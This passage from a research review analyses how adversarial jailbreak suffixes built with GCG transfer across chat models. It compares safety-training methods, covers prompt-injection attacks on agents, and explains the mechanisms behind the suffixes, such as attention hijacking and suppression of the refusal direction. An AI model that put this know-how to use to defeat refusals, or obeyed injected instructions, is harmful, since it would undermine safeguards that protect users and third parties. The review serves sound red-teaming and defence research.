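Besides testing different models, the 13-model study uses a more varied set of requests than the 2023 one, a trained judge instead of a list of refusal phrases, and a longer search. Any of these last three differences could have lowered the transfer rates.

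Meade and colleagues returned to the original settings. They built three suffixes on the two Vicunas and two Guanacos, using 25 random requests from the original collection and 500 search steps. They tested the suffixes on 388 other requests, checked the replies for refusal phrases, and reported the best of the three suffixes for each model. The results were similar to those from 2023 for both Vicunas, the smaller Guanaco and MPT. The suffixes had no effect on Llama 2 7B Chat.

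Llama 2 resisted the suffixes under both the old and new settings, so neither the judge nor the choice of requests explains its resistance. The researchers therefore attribute the disagreement to the wider range of models and say that their findings do not contradict the earlier results. When they repeated their own transfer tests with the refusal-phrase measure, they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

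The reproduction's match on four models is weaker support for the 2023 claim than it appears, because only MPT tests transfer. The other three, both Vicunas and the smaller Guanaco, were source models in this experiment.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation

Meade and colleagues next asked whether the type of safety training explains the difference. They compared preference-optimised models with models that had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning. Some of the supervised models learned by imitating other chat models. Vicuna, for example, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers made DistilLlama2 by fine-tuning a base Llama 2 model on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. Saferpaca was trained on ordinary instructions and 2,000 safety examples, and SelfAlign on examples that a model had generated under a few written guidelines.

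The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers without a trigger, averaged over five sets of requests. It also shows how much triggers built directly on that model raised the success rate after 100 search steps.

| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers without a trigger | Added success rate after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Preference optimisation | 0.0% | 0 points |
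| Starling 7B β | Preference optimisation | 1.0% | 0 points |
| DistilLlama2 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2% | 40 points or more |
| Saferpaca 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.1% | 40 points or more |
| SelfAlign 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 4.8% | 40 points or more |
| Vicuna 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 12.0% | 40 points or more |

DistilLlama2 refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably as the model it was trained to imitate, but it did not acquire that model's resistance to triggers. A short search was enough to find a trigger that overcame its refusals. A developer who tested only harmful requests without triggers would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

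Triggers built on other models followed the same pattern. For each receiving model, the researchers picked the source whose triggers transferred best from 21 single models and groups of models. Even then, almost nothing transferred to Llama 2 7B Chat or Starling, while Koala and Saferpaca were highly vulnerable. The researchers consider an increase of about 20 points in success rate substantial for transfer, since most triggers added 50 points or less on the model they were built on.

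A 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model was an exception to this pattern. Meade and colleagues trained two copies of it on the same safety data, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the better answer in each pair. GCG broke both copies equally fast and reached similar success rates. Meade and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work properly.

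This exception deserves more weight than a typical single-model result because it comes from the study's only comparison in which the training method alone differed. The developers of the large preference-optimised models also had more safety data, and several of these models had been tested extensively by people trying to make them misbehave. The extra data and testing could explain the models' resistance, and the researchers name data and scale as possible causes.

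Later work also casts doubt on preference optimisation as the cause. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models, which are available at each stage of training. They used GCG to build a separate suffix for each of 200 harmful requests, and repeated this with ten random seeds. The success rate was 31% after supervised fine-tuning, 52% after DPO and 54% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The order was the same for two other attacks that use no gradients. *Risk Under Pressure* allows each search only ten steps, against an average of about 1,730 in the 13-model study, so the result concerns attackers with little computing time. The rates also include any requests that the models would have answered without a suffix.

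*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) reports a smaller difference in the same direction. GCG succeeded on 3% to 8% of attempts against the base versions of four models, and on 5% to 13% against the versions trained with DPO.

Preference optimisation evidently does not guarantee resistance to triggers, and it can even reduce a model's existing resistance. The behaviour that the training rewards probably matters more than the method. Preference data that mostly rewards helpful answers could make a model more willing to comply, while data full of attempted attacks could make it less willing. None of these studies tested this directly by varying the content of the data while keeping the method fixed.

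### Best runs and average runs

Meade and colleagues claim that GCG does not reliably find triggers that transfer to preference-optimised models, and that the triggers it does find do not work consistently. By "reliably" they mean in most runs, and by "consistently" they mean on most other models. They do not claim that no trigger can transfer, so a single trigger that worked on every model would be compatible with their claim if most runs failed to find one.

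*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* seems to take the opposite position, calling GCG suffixes "inherently universal and transferable" even when the search uses one model and one request. But it illustrates this with the best suffix found, which may transfer much better than the average one. Suppose three runs produce suffixes that raise the attack success rate on a receiving model by 0, 0 and 45 points. Someone who runs the search once should expect the average gain of 15 points, but an attacker can get the maximum of 45 by making several suffixes and testing each on the receiving model. The maximum is often more relevant to a developer deciding whether to worry, because one person can find a good suffix and share it with everyone else. The average tells a researcher more about whether models have a common weakness that any search will find.

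Some of the negative results hold whether one uses the average or the maximum. Added success rates cannot be negative, so an average of exactly zero means that every suffix scored zero and the maximum is zero too. In the 2024 preprint, the average is exactly zero for three receiving models: the larger Gemma, Llama 2 7B Chat and the newer Starling. None of the nine suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco raised the success rate on these models for any of the three source groups.

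Nine failures do not rule out an occasional success, though. If each run independently produces a transferable suffix with probability $p$, the probability that all nine fail is $(1-p)^9$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.28. The experiment is therefore compatible with a success rate anywhere from zero to roughly one in four, and at the upper end of that range an attacker could find a transferable suffix by repeating the run.

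Another possible objection is that each search was limited to 24 hours, and longer runs might have found better triggers. However, the average run was more than three times as long as the 2023 runs, and the original settings also produced no transfer to Llama 2. The limit matters more for triggers built on preference-optimised models, where some searches ended without finding a trigger that worked even on the source model. Meade and colleagues reply that a 24-hour search already takes more computation than an ordinary attacker has. That was a reasonable estimate in 2024, but it does not show that the models are safe from a well-funded group.

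Results for commercial models are hard to interpret. Zou and colleagues warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and expected their examples to stop working. Blocking the published suffixes would not stop new ones, but training on similar text might, and companies can also add filters that outsiders cannot see. The later study found little transfer to GPT-4, which could mean that the model had always been resistant or that OpenAI had fixed it. For this reason, Meade and colleagues base their conclusions on open models, whose weights stay the same.

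Published results also differ on how well GCG works on its own source model. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects five published success rates for Llama 2 7B, ranging from 23.7% to 88%. They vary partly because they measure different things. The 88% comes from a 2023 paper that tested one suffix on the 25 requests used to build it, and the same paper reports 56% for suffixes built separately for each request. Transfer rates are subject to the same uncertainty, so a difference of 10 or 20 points between two papers may be weak evidence of a difference between the models.

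### Transfer between newer open models

All 13 models in the study date from 2023 or 2024. Later measurements cover newer models, but none repeats the study's full design, which included several runs, many receiving models and a test without the trigger.

Xiao and colleagues come closest in the number of receiving models. They ran ordinary GCG as a baseline for their own search method, three times with Llama 2 7B Chat as the source model and once with Yi 1.5 9B. They tested the triggers on 200 requests, and the table gives the share that a trained judge counted as successful attacks.

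| Model attacked | Trigger from Llama 2 7B | Trigger from Yi 1.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 73.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.2% | 58.0% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 49.8% | 70.5% (source) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.3% | 49.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.7% (source) | 6.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 5.8% | 7.0% |

Triggers built on Llama 2 worked better on Mistral, Vicuna and Qwen2 than on Llama 2 itself, but these high figures may be weak evidence of transfer. Every prompt also contained fixed text besides the trigger, and the researchers do not report how the models responded to that text alone. Some models may have complied because of the fixed text rather than the trigger.

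The low figures do not have this problem, because the extra text could only have helped the attack. Gemma complied with at most 7% of requests with either trigger, and Llama 2 complied with 6.5% with the trigger from Yi. Gemma and Llama 2 were also two of the three families that resisted transfer in the 13-model study, which used a different judge and different requests.

Other recent figures are lower. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that transferred suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model. The source model is Tülu 3 in their text but a small Qwen2.5 model in their results table, so it is unclear whether the suffixes transferred between model families. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) found suffixes on Qwen2.5 3B with an evolutionary search instead of gradients. These suffixes raised Llama 3.2 3B's rate of harmful answers from 6.0% to 13.8%.

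*SALSA* (2026), by contrast, reports a 100% success rate on three newer models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, using suffixes sampled from a distribution learned on smaller models. Generating suffixes this way shows that transferable ones exist, but not that one fixed trigger works on every request.

Changes to a single model can also stop a trigger from working. *Snare* (2026) found that suffixes from one model had almost no effect on a copy with a small set of additional trained weights, and vice versa. However, the copy was trained as a defence against suffixes, so ordinary fine-tuning may reduce transfer much less.

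### A suffix for German and a suffix against refusals

The rates so far are all for harmful requests, so they cannot show whether suffixes in general fail to transfer or only those that target refusals. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, compared the two cases using the same search. The search starts from steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. One makes a model answer in German. Another makes it less likely to refuse, and is the reverse of the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and on harmless requests.

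Using a steering vector normally requires access to the model's internals while it generates text. Akar looked for suffixes that produce similar activations through ordinary input. The search works like GCG, but it minimizes the squared distance between the activations with the suffix and those with the steering vector. Akar built one German suffix per source model on 20 ordinary prompts, and one anti-refusal suffix on 22 harmful requests. The table shows how each suffix performed on related models with the same prompts.

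| Source model | Model tested | Answers in German | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Source model | 90.0% | 45.5% |
| | Gemma 1.1 2B | 65.0% | 9.1% |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Source model | 95.0% | 45.5% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 95.0% | 31.8% |
| | Qwen3 4B | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Source model | 95.0% | 36.4% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 95.0% | 4.5% |

The German suffixes kept most of their effect on four of the five receiving models, but the anti-refusal suffixes did so on only one, Qwen2.5 1.5B. On the others, the anti-refusal suffixes produced at most two harmful answers out of 22. Four of the models in the experiment gave one to three harmful answers with no suffix, so these results don't show that the suffixes had any effect.

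A second set of 20 harmful requests gave similar results. The Qwen suffix reached 40% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 25% on Qwen3 4B, while the Gemma and Llama suffixes reached only 5% to 10% on related models. The exact rates are uncertain because each suffix comes from a single run and each transfer is between models from the same developer. The gap between the two behaviours is too large for that uncertainty to explain, at least for Gemma and Llama.

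The anti-refusal suffixes were also weaker to begin with, so they had less effect to transfer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama suffix dropped from eight harmful answers to one, while the German suffix for the same pair of models did not weaken.

In another test, a second language model rewrote each suffix as readable text halfway through the search. The German suffix from Gemma 2 2B then worked on Gemma 2 9B for all 30 test prompts, compared with 5% of the original prompts before this change. Rewritten anti-refusal suffixes still succeeded on no more than 10% of requests to any new model. This difference would be expected if the German suffix had become an understandable instruction, because any competent chat model will answer in German when asked, but no plain instruction persuades all of them to stop refusing.

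### Transfer to a recent commercial model

For commercial models, the best recent evidence concerns a related attack called prompt injection. The attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page, and an AI agent reads it while working for someone else. The trigger has to make the agent obey the hidden instruction, which may be one that a chat model would follow if its own user gave it.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested agents in simulated offices, banks, travel services and messaging systems. They used GCG to optimise tokens before and after a fixed instruction, and counted a success only if the agent carried out the action, such as sending an unauthorised email. This criterion avoids disputes over what counts as a harmful reply. The attack succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3 4B, a small open model.

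Triggers optimised for several tasks at once also worked on tasks they were not optimised for, so they were universal in the same sense as other triggers. But attacks optimised on the study's small open models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, did not transfer to GPT-5, the only commercial model the researchers attacked.

GPT-5 was still vulnerable to some automated attacks. When Hofer and colleagues used a black-box search that queried GPT-5 directly and revised its instructions after each reply, about 5% of the attacks succeeded.

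## Why one sequence works on many inputs and models

A trigger can work on hundreds of unseen requests and still fail on a second model, so success across requests and success across models may have different causes. Explanations of triggers for older classifiers mostly concern patterns in the training data. Explanations for chat models concern the computation inside the network, and most of them explain why a suffix works on many requests but not why it works on another model.

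### Words that go with a label

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each premise, they had to write one sentence that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. A quick way to contradict "A man is playing a guitar" is to write that nobody is playing, or that the man is asleep. Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that habits like these make certain words associated with certain labels. If triggers exploit these associations, they should be among the words most strongly associated with the target label, and other strongly associated words should work as triggers without any search.

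Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the tie between a word and a label:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\; p(\text{label})}$$

The fraction compares how often the word and the label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose the three labels are equally common and a word occurs 1,000 times, 900 of them in contradictions. Its PMI with "contradiction" is log(0.9 ÷ 0.333), or 0.99. A word that occurs only three times, always in contradictions, gets 1.10 and would rank higher despite almost no evidence. To prevent this, the usual calculation adds 100 to every count, which changes the two scores to 0.84 and 0.02.

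Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI hypotheses this way and looked up ten triggers for each target label.

| Target label | Triggers above the 95th percentile | Examples (percentile) | Lowest-ranked trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 10 of 10 | "nobody" (100), "sleeping" (99.99) | "none" (97.1) |
| Neutral | 8 of 10 | "winning" (100), "vacation" (99.99) | "adoptive" (27.2) |
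| Entailment | 5 of 10 | "least" (99.99), "near" (99.95) | "conspicuous" (22.1) |

"Nobody" has the highest PMI with "contradiction" of any word. Putting one of three other high-ranking words in front of the hypotheses of entailment pairs also lowered the accuracy of DA, one of the two source models, from 89.5% to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". Counting words in the training data, without access to a model, therefore produced attacks almost as strong as those from the gradient search. As with "nobody", some of DA's new predictions may be correct for the altered hypotheses.

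This account also predicts transfer between models trained on the same data, and the triggers did transfer to the held-out SNLI model. It doesn't predict the triggers with low PMI, such as "adoptive". A rare word may work as a trigger because its embedding is close to those of more common words. "Siblings" and "brothers" are both strong triggers for "neutral", and "adoptive" may share their effect because it appears in similar contexts. Wallace and colleagues did not test this. They also did not retrain a model on data without the word patterns, which would show directly whether the patterns cause the weakness.

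### Why "entailment" is a difficult target

Triggers easily change entailment predictions to other labels, but rarely change other predictions to "entailment". With each of the five most effective trigger words for contradiction pairs, DA labelled 29% to 36% of the pairs "neutral" and at most 2.9% "entailment", down from 5.1% without a trigger.

This fits the suspicion of Wallace and colleagues that models are biased towards "entailment" when two sentences share many words. No fixed word can raise the overlap for every pair, since "guitar" would increase it with a premise about a musician and reduce it with one about a dog. Consistent with this, only half of the triggers in the table for "entailment" rank near the top by PMI, which suggests that few single words are strong evidence for that label. The researchers did not test the idea directly, for example by comparing pairs with high and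 low overlap.

### Question types and answer types

A question-answering model has no fixed labels, so Wallace and colleagues instead calculated the PMI between the question type and the four tokens before and after each correct answer in SQuAD. "Because" ranks first among tokens that come before the answers to "why" questions, and it is also in the "why" trigger found by the search. Other trigger tokens lack this association. For example, "how" is in the "who" trigger but never occurs in the four tokens before the answer to a "who" question.

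Triggers made from associated words also worked poorly. For each question type, the researchers surrounded the planted answer with random picks from the ten tokens with the highest PMI, repeated this twenty times and kept the best result. On BiDAF, the source model, the success rate for "who" questions was 25.5%, well above the 13.8% for the planted answer alone. For the other three types, it was within about three points of that baseline, and for one of them, "why" questions, it was zero. The optimised triggers reached 31.6% to 42.9%.

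Random picks ignore word order, which might explain part of the failure. Even the best of the ten shuffled "why" triggers succeeded on only 6.5% of questions. But shuffled versions of the "where" trigger still averaged 34.8%, compared with 19.9% for the best set of associated words, so the search had also found better words than the counts did. For "who", "when" and "where" questions, the best shuffled version came within four percentage points of the original, so several orders work.

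A better explanation is type matching, in which a model picks whatever looks like the right kind of answer, such as a person for "who" or a date for "when". Sugawara and colleagues showed in 2018 that question-answering models often give the same answer when only the question word remains. Wallace and colleagues reduced every SQuAD question to its question word and added the triggers. BiDAF then returned the planted answer to 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and to 96% of "why" questions.

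Given only a question word such as "who?", BiDAF chose the planted answer over every other candidate in the paragraph almost every time. This is hardly an error, since any person in the paragraph would answer a bare "who?", but it shows a preference for the planted answer. The remaining words of the question must therefore account for nearly all of the trigger's failures on full questions. Type matching also explains why the attacker can replace the planted answer with another of the same type. A different name in the "who" trigger raised its success rate from 34.4% to 40.8%, and a different date in the "when" trigger raised it from 39.4% to 45.3%.

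Type matching does not explain why the same trigger works much better on one model than on another. For example, the "who" trigger worked much better on BiDAF than on the version with ELMo embeddings.

### Where a trigger lies among other texts

For text generators, which have neither labels nor spans, Subhash and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a trigger works on GPT-2 because the model's internal representation of it lies in the same region as those of the texts it was built to produce. If so, GPT-2 processes a string that is nonsense to a human reader much like a meaningful passage on the subject, and continues accordingly. The trigger should then lie close to its target sentences and to unseen sentences of the same kind, and far from everything else.

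To test this, they compared the 2019 GPT-2 trigger with nine groups of sentences, including its target sentences, other racist sentences, and sentences about climate change. They ran each sentence through GPT-2 and averaged the final layer's token vectors to get a single vector of 768 numbers. They then used UMAP, a method that reduces the number of dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The trigger was nearest to its target sentences and the other racist sentences. This held on average for four distance measures and for reductions to between 3 and 250 dimensions.

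Two more triggers, one built on sentences claiming that the Earth is flat and one on sentences opposing vaccination, were also nearest to text on their own subjects. But they were also close to sentences that took the opposite side, and their outputs sometimes took that side. Heidenreich and Williams had also found it hard to control which side GPT-2's output takes. A trigger's position seems to reflect the subject of the sentences it was built on more than the opinion they express.

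The evidence for this hypothesis is weak. It comes from three triggers, and the researchers caution that reducing the dimensions may give an incomplete picture. They tried three reduction methods and presented the one they found most useful. The closeness also has a simpler possible explanation. All three triggers contain ordinary words about their subjects, such as "earth" and "vaccinated", and any string with those words might land in the same region, whether or not it works as a trigger. Random strings that contain the same words but have no effect on the output would be a good control, but none of the comparison groups used them.

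Subhash and colleagues also altered the 2019 trigger and ran it on OPT-350M. Only 6 of its 24 possible word orders produced coherent racist text. When they replaced its last word, the only one with a clear meaning, with each of 100 random English words, only five of the new strings produced problematic text. That one ordinary word contributes much of the effect, although Wallace and colleagues had found that it almost never made GPT-2 produce racist text on its own. A full explanation would therefore have to include what the nonsense tokens add.

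### Attention to the suffix

Subhash and colleagues initially suspected that trigger tokens receive an unusual share of a model's attention, but they found no conclusive evidence of this in a review classifier. The evidence is much stronger in chat models.

Attention is the part of a language model that brings information from earlier tokens into the vector for the current one. Each earlier token contributes a vector, scaled by a weight between 0 and 1. A layer contains several attention heads, and each head calculates its own weights. In a chat model, the last few tokens before the reply are always the same, because a fixed template marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins. The first word of the reply depends on the vector for the last template token.

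Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined one suffix that works on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They added it to 128 harmful requests and looked at the eight attention heads that normally contribute most to a refusal. At the last token, these heads gave most of their attention to the harmful request when there was no suffix. Adding the suffix shifted their attention to it and sharply reduced their contribution to refusal. Random suffixes of the same length did not have this effect.

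Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied whether this shift explains why some suffixes work on more requests than others. They ran GCG 300 times on Gemma 2 2B, each time with a single harmful request, and added suffixes from intermediate steps of the runs to make a set of 1,200. They tried each suffix on 741 requests and defined its universality as the share on which it succeeded.

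Although GCG had optimised each suffix for one request, most worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Some universality therefore appears even when GCG doesn't optimise for it. The amount also depends on the model. In separate runs with ten requests and three random seeds, the average success rate was 11% on Gemma 2 2B, 2% on Llama 3.1 8B and 35% on Qwen2.5 1.5B.

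To measure how much a suffix contributes, the researchers defined a dominance score. Let $y_i$ be the vector that token $i$ contributes to the last template token in some layer, added up over the attention heads, and let $y$ be the sum of these vectors over all tokens. The score of a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{\big(\sum_{i \in T} y_i\big)\cdot y}{\|y\|^2}$$

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0.5, −1) and the template (0.5, 0). The total is (4, 0), and the scores are 12/16 = 0.75 for the suffix and 2/16 = 0.125 for each of the others. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. To "hijack the context" means to have a much higher score than the other groups.

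In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other text in the same place, including random words, irrelevant facts, style instructions, and hand-written commands to comply. When a GCG suffix succeeded, the harmful request itself scored close to zero.

### Blocking and copying the attention

A high score could be a side effect of a successful attack. To test whether the attention helps attacks succeed, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked the attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked attention to the template tokens. Blocking attention to other groups, such as the first words of the reply, only occasionally made an attack fail.

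The suffix does more than make the model begin by agreeing. When the researchers repeated the test with the agreeing words already in place at the start of the reply, blocking the path to the template tokens still stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes.

The reverse test used 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair made the same request, but one had a suffix that failed and the other a suffix that worked. Copying the attention output at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one made the attack succeed in most cases. Also copying it at a few tokens of the reply helped slightly more. The path to the template tokens is therefore necessary for almost all of these attacks and sufficient for most of them, at least on Gemma 2 2B.

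These two tests explain how a suffix works. To study why some suffixes are more universal than others, the researchers averaged the dominance score over a set of requests for each of 350 suffixes and compared it with the suffix's universality. The rank correlation was 0.55 in layer 20 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62). On Qwen2.5 1.5B, with 100 suffixes, it was 0.62 in layer 21. The relationship held even in cases where the model refused, so a high score is not just a consequence of the model's decision to comply.

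A correlation of 0.55 is moderate and leaves about 70% of the variation in the suffixes' ranks unexplained. Layers near the beginning and end of the network showed no relationship. Layer 20 was among the best layers, but a second set of requests gave similar values, so the figure is probably not the result of a lucky choice of layer. The interval may be too narrow because several of the suffixes can come from different steps of the same search.

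Some evidence suggests that the relationship is causal. When the researchers rewarded this attention during the search, the average universality of the suffixes nearly doubled on Gemma, though the gain on Qwen was within the margin of error. Weakening the strongest attention links while the model runs has the opposite effect and could serve as a defence.

The dominance score measures how much a suffix contributes to the last template token, but not what it contributes. A long irrelevant passage could in principle crowd out the request without making a model comply. Ben-Tov and colleagues list two open questions: what the suffix contributes, and what role the parts of each layer other than attention play. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) distinguishes the attention heads that an attack suppresses from those that stay robust after it has succeeded, so a successful suffix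 does not have to affect all the heads that process a harmful request.

### The push away from refusal

The missing content may be the refusal direction, which Akar's anti-refusal suffixes were built to counteract. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it from the activations mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, so the direction has a causal role in refusals.

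The suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied on Qwen 1.8B Chat almost removed the refusal direction from the model's activations at the last token. With no suffix or a random one, those activations pointed strongly along the direction. With the optimised suffix, they looked like the activations for harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues note that earlier work had isolated a direction for harmfulness and found that suffixes hardly change it, so a model may still represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

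That experiment covered one suffix and one model. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on four models, with 10,000 GCG suffixes for each. They ran the search 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, using different random seeds. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

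Let $r$ be the refusal direction, $a_i$ the activations for request $i$ alone, and $a_{ij}$ the activations for the same request followed by suffix $j$. The suffix push is the drop in alignment with the refusal direction:

$$\Delta_{ij} = a_i \cdot r - a_{ij} \cdot r$$

The orthogonal shift is the distance that the activations move at right angles to that direction. If $p(a)$ is the part of $a$ that lies along $r$, the shift is

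$$\delta_{ij} = \big\|\,(a_{ij} - p(a_{ij})) - (a_i - p(a_i))\,\big\|$$

For example, let $r$ be (1, 0), and suppose a suffix moves the activations from (5, 1) to (2, 5). The push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4. The researchers also recorded each request's refusal connectivity, $a_i \cdot r$, which is its alignment with the refusal direction before any suffix is added. Here it is 5.

They used logistic regression to estimate how well each quantity predicts success, first one at a time and then all together. The regression accounts for some requests being easier and some suffixes stronger than others. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the log-odds of success when the quantity rises by one standard deviation, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

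| Quantity | Estimated | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | Alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| | Together | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | Alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| | Together | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Refusal connectivity | Alone | 0.31 (n.s.) | −1.54 | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) |
| | Together | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (n.s.) |

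Suffix push, or how far a suffix moves the activations away from the refusal direction, predicts success on all four models. On Qwen, one extra standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by about 13 when push is the only predictor. The orthogonal shift, or how far the suffix moves the activations in other directions, looks important on three of the models when tested alone, but most of its effect disappears or reverses once the regression includes push. Suffixes with a large push tend to have a large orthogonal shift too, and the push seems to matter more.

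Refusal connectivity, which is how far a request's activations start along the refusal direction, matters mainly when push is held constant. Push is the starting alignment with that direction minus the final alignment, so for a given push, a request that starts further along the direction also ends further along it. The results fit the idea that success depends on where the activations end up.

Together, the quantities account for 69% of the variation in success on Qwen, 59% on Llama 2 and 50% on Vicuna, but only 19% on Llama 3.2.

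### Similar requests are a poor guide

Another possible explanation is that a suffix fits the content of the request it was built on, and so works on requests with similar content. Ball and colleagues tested this by comparing the embeddings of the original request and the new one. Similarity helped only a little. When the embeddings were the model's own activations, similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation, with coefficients from 0.06 on Vicuna to 0.65 on Qwen. The effect was weaker with embeddings from a separate model.

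If suffixes adapted to the subject of their source request, the effect would be stronger. The weak effect suggests that they act on something most harmful requests have in common, and alignment with the refusal direction is an obvious candidate. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others.

### How much of this is cause

Push and success both come from the same run of the model, and a model about to comply will have activations that point less towards refusal, whatever made it comply. The regression alone therefore cannot show that push causes success. A causal role is plausible, though, because Arditi and colleagues stopped refusals by removing the refusal direction.

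Ball and colleagues ran two interventions, with weak results in the expected direction. When they rephrased requests, the correlation between the change in refusal connectivity and the change in success rate was −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. They also changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with more push. The success rate was 1.4% with the ordinary search and 2.1% with the best of six changed versions, but two of the six did worse than the ordinary one. The effect might be larger if push were the main cause of transfer between requests, although a stronger reward for push may also have interfered with the rest of the objective.

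In the same study, suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes built on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, push and refusal connectivity predicted success much as they had within Qwen. Transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2 succeeded too rarely to show a pattern. The researchers describe Llama 3.2 as the more strongly safety-trained model, so a suffix strong enough to work on it may also work on a less resistant model. But Qwen was also the most vulnerable of the four models to its own suffixes, so the asymmetry may reflect only how easily each receiving model fails.

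### Attacks on the input and on the representation

Each model has its own refusal direction in its own internal coordinates, so it is not obvious why a suffix that works on one model's direction would affect another's. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (October 2025), Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a general rule that attacks on the input can transfer between models, but attacks on a model's internal representations transfer only if the two models' representations are aligned.

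They proved this for a simple case. Let a network turn input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and compute the output $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the output weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input affects them equally. Now add a vector $\delta$ to the representation instead. The output of the first network changes by $w \cdot \delta$, and that of the second by

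$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot\delta = w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

The two changes are equal only if $Q$ does not alter the effect of $\delta$ on the output. If $Q$ is a random rotation in 768 dimensions, the strongest attack on the first network has an effect on the second that is, on average, about 3% as large, and half the time it is in the wrong direction.

The proof assumes that the two networks behave identically, which already implies that input attacks transfer perfectly. The experiments, which used ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, are more informative. Universal patterns added to the images worked almost as well on new classifiers as on the source classifiers. Patterns added to an internal layer worked on the source classifiers but much less well on new ones. Of these, patterns added at the first layer transferred best, perhaps because the representations had diverged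 least by that point.

For language models, the researchers optimised soft prompts, which are adjustable embeddings like the prefix that Baser and colleagues used. Each prompt was 80 embeddings long and came before a harmful request. The researchers built prompts on eight models and tried each one on models with embeddings of the same length. Most had little or no effect on any model except the one they were built on. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the results varied widely between repeated runs. The researchers also didn't build text suffixes on the same eight models for comparison, and relied instead on the transfer rates that Zou and colleagues had reported in 2023.

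Earlier studies had found that adversarial images do not transfer between vision-language models, which combine a language model with an image encoder. One study built text suffixes on two such models at a time, from a set of 16, and tested them on the other 14. The suffixes succeeded on up to 100% of requests on some of those models and on no requests on others. They tended to do better on models that contained the same language model as the ones they were built on. Input attacks can therefore transfer, but that general rule doesn't predict when they will.

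Soft prompts did transfer within one group of models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies along the way. Soft prompts built on one of these 13 models often worked just as well on the others. The average cosine similarity between the models' internal vectors was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different developers. On a second measure, which ignores rotation, some unrelated pairs also scored as high as 0.99. This fits the proof, because a soft prompt transfers only when both models use the same coordinates, not just a similar structure.

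A trigger attacks a model through its input text, and each model looks up the trigger's tokens in its own embedding table. A trigger found on one model can transfer to another to the extent that both respond to text in the same way. Chat models from different developers share much of their training text but not their safety training, so they may respond similarly to most inputs but refuse different ones. That would be consistent with the failed transfers in the 13-model study.

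### Similar models, similar weaknesses

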